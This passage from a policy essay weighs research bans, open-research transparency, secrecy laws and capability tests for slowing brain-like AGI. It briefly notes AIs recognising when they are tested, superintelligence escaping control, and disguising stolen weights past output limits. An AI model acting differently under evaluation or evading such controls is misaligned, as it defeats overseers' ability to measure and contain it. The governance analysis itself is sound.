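Even so, a ban could cause a long delay without catching everyone. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. If the discovery takes a fixed amount of effort, a cut to 10% would stretch Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years to between 50 and 250 years. The true delay would probably be shorter. Research on toy models needs little investment, so it might fall by less than research at large companies, and AI agents could replace some of the researchers who left. Small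 models that run on consumer hardware would be particularly hard to detect.

### Plan A's transparency

Plan A would slow algorithmic progress too, but it would require AI companies to publish nearly all their research, including their code and experimental results. They would keep private the trained weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive information. The public could also rent chips in the same data centres and run their own experiments on the newest models.

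The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that bad regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects, and that regulation will be better if outsiders can check companies' safety claims. Publication would also weaken the incentive to race, since a company would have to share any new algorithm with its competitors immediately. The plan compares this approach with two more secretive ones and guesses how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under each.

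| Approach | What may leave the research data centres | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Trained models, redacted reports and the researchers themselves | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Trained models, but no researchers or reports | 14% |

These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. The averages also combine kinds of progress that differ greatly in how easily they leak. A huge collection of training exercises is hard to steal, but a researcher can memorise a new architecture. Byrnes's "simple(ish) core of intelligence" would be among the easiest discoveries to leak, so even the strictest of the three approaches might not contain it.

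Plan A accepts that a new kind of AI would reach secret projects as soon as someone discovered it, so its main defence is to prevent the discovery. Governments would steer companies towards larger training runs, and towards improvements that are hard to copy or work only at large scale. If they saw a company pursuing a dangerous new approach, they could agree to ban that approach.

Removing the commercial value of secret algorithms might work well for slowing down companies that need large data centres. It offers much less control over researchers with toy models, who don't need Plan A's data centres. Academics often publish without expecting any profit, so they would still have their reasons to publish. Companies sometimes give research away too, as Google did with the transformer, which a commenter on LessWrong pointed out.

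Low compute requirements would also weaken Plan A's protection for trained weights. The research data centres could send out only about one megabyte a second in total. At that rate, a thief would need about 19 years to copy 600 terabytes, but only 28 hours to copy an AGI that takes up 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's revised limit on human memory. The public would receive a copy of everything that left, so a thief would have to disguise the weights.

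Transparency has benefits even if it fails to stop an efficient algorithm. In Planned Obsolescence, an employee of the AI evaluator METR describes having to justify in advance every piece of information that METR asked companies to let it publish. With open research, outsiders could look for problems they had not thought to ask about. But Planned Obsolescence calls total transparency "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

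The variant of Plan A mentioned earlier would leave algorithms unrestricted but limit the supply of chips much more tightly. It avoids censoring anyone and would leave fewer chips on which to run a dangerous algorithm. If Barnett's figures are typical, though, about half of the useful innovations would need so little hardware that a shortage might barely delay them. Plan A is meant to delay the algorithm, but it would leave more chips ready to run it. The less someone expects steering research to prevent the discovery, the better the variant looks.

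### The case for secrecy

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued against open research. The commenter expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wants legal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge about learning algorithms. Researchers would need security clearances, as people working on military radar do. Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that neither country had to trust the other's claims.

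One of Plan A's authors replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to them if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another participant raised a more serious problem. If both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly run many superintelligences. The foreign officials in each laboratory would ensure that both governments had the algorithm, and running it would take so little hardware that cheating would be almost impossible to detect.

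The original commenter accepted much of this, and was 95% confident that humans would go extinct within three years even if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm. Secrecy was meant to delay the discovery and give people more time to find a way to avoid extinction.

The benefit of restricting an algorithm to two governments depends on how dangerous each user is. If each user has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 19% with two users and practically 100% with 20,000, so secrecy greatly reduces the risk. But if any superintelligence is almost certain to escape control, two users are nearly as dangerous as 20,000, and secrecy helps only before the algorithm is discovered.

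### Patents, codes and bombs

The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government bar patent applicants from publishing or even using their inventions. Officials have issued hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography. The law works because inventors have to show the government their ideas to get a patent. AI researchers usually put their papers and code online without asking permission, so a similar law would need to make them submit their work to the government before publishing it.

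Secrecy also can't stop someone else from having the same idea. By 1973, British intelligence had secretly worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea in 1976. Until 1996, the United States also used its arms export rules to hold back the private development and use of cryptography. The rules slowed its spread, but it is now in every web browser.

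Nuclear secrecy is much stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out, unless the government decides to release it. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies. Secrecy has been more successful against small groups, but they also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get. If AGI runs on a gaming card, building it requires nothing that hard to get, so preventing it would depend entirely on secrecy.

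The law might not survive a court challenge either. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case when the information came out elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government would block speech before it was published, which American courts rarely allow.

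### Laser enrichment

Uranium enrichment is a closer comparison, because a new method could make bombs much easier to build. Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope that bombs need, so countries usually concentrate that isotope with large numbers of gas centrifuges. Since the 1970s, researchers have also explored separating the isotopes with lasers. During the LessWrong argument about training a superintelligence on a laptop, one participant said that nothing seems to rule out using lasers to enrich kilograms of uranium in a basement, with parts that anyone can buy.

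As far as this participant knew, basic research that might lead to laser enrichment of uranium is legal everywhere. Authorities would certainly visit someone building a system to enrich kilograms of uranium, but people can invent new lasers and publish the details without being questioned. In the 1980s, the participant's former PhD adviser wrote a book with a chapter on laser separation that suggested directions for further research and did not mention that this might be dangerous.

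No radically cheap way to enrich uranium with lasers has appeared in about fifty years. The best-known laser technique costs roughly as much as centrifuges, or somewhat more. This shows that a dangerous shortcut can stay undiscovered for decades without a ban on basic research. But it is weak evidence that banning the last steps of research would hold back AI, since the physics may just be difficult and far more people work on learning algorithms. Governments could also still monitor raw uranium if a cheap laser method existed, while an AGI's owner might need nothing unusual.

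Oliver Habryka argued that governments could contain AI without mass surveillance by treating it in much the same way. Officials would ignore most computer science but visit anyone who tried to publish a method that doubled training efficiency. He expected this to stop most large-scale investment, at least within a country. Another participant replied that it would slow the core research that leads to AGI at most somewhat, while greatly slowing the final engineering and its visible results. If so, governments would see fewer impressive products as signs that AGI was close, though specialists might still notice that researchers were coming to understand intelligence.

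### Doing the safety work first

Byrnes wants AGI to arrive later, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he calls even discussing regulation of toy models and online papers a waste of time, because he thinks such regulation is so unlikely. Even China's proposed export controls exempt published research, which supports his pessimism.

Byrnes also fears that campaigns against LLMs will help the researchers trying to replace them. These researchers can say they dislike LLMs too, and many describe their work as making AI more "controllable" or "robust". He believes most of them have sincerely convinced themselves of this and will convince regulators too. A government that restricted LLMs and funded supposedly safer alternatives could therefore speed up the research he considers most dangerous.

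Byrnes would rather have people work out how to make brain-like AGI safe well before anyone can build it. If ASI takes only a few person-years of work after the first impressive results, there will be little time left to solve the problem. A published solution would be as easy to copy as the algorithm itself, which would help because tens of thousands of groups might need it. But every group would have to use it correctly, and a group that wanted an AGI for an attack might not want it to be safe.

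A research ban could allow more time for this work, but it could also hinder it. Someone designing a safe reward function needs to know how the AGI learns, and a paper explaining that might help other people build it. The MIRI agreement would need to let some researchers study brain-like AGI under supervision, which means trusting them with the ideas it is meant to suppress.

### Limits on what AI can do

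Governments could instead limit an AI's abilities, whatever algorithm or hardware it uses. They would need a way to measure those abilities, and one candidate for LLMs is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

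perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens in a text, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had spread probability evenly over four possibilities for each token. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity does not measure much of what makes LLMs capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still build a far more capable model.

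Perplexity would be an even worse measure of brain-like AGI. A system that learned by acting in virtual worlds might not assign probabilities to words. If it could read, a tester could ask it to guess the next word of a web page, but it would probably do badly, because people are worse at this than even small LLMs. An AGI could do original science and still get a worse score than an old chatbot. A limit on perplexity would also give companies a reason to develop AI that doesn't learn by predicting text.

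A better test for brain-like AGI would measure how quickly an AI learned an unfamiliar skill from a fixed amount of experience. Such tests could also help enforce a research ban. If governments had frozen training compute and a company's new model was unexpectedly good, inspectors would have reason to suspect a forbidden algorithm. But Scher warns that AIs increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that a test can't establish an upper limit on what an AI can do. Inspectors also need access to the AI, which a secret project would not give them.

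The timing is difficult even with an honest developer. The MIRI agreement describes limits on abilities as preferable, but it limits compute because nobody can reliably predict what an AI will be able to do before training it. Developers could test a brain-like AGI during training, but they would have to do so very often, because at 100 times human speed it would gain more than eight years of experience between monthly tests.
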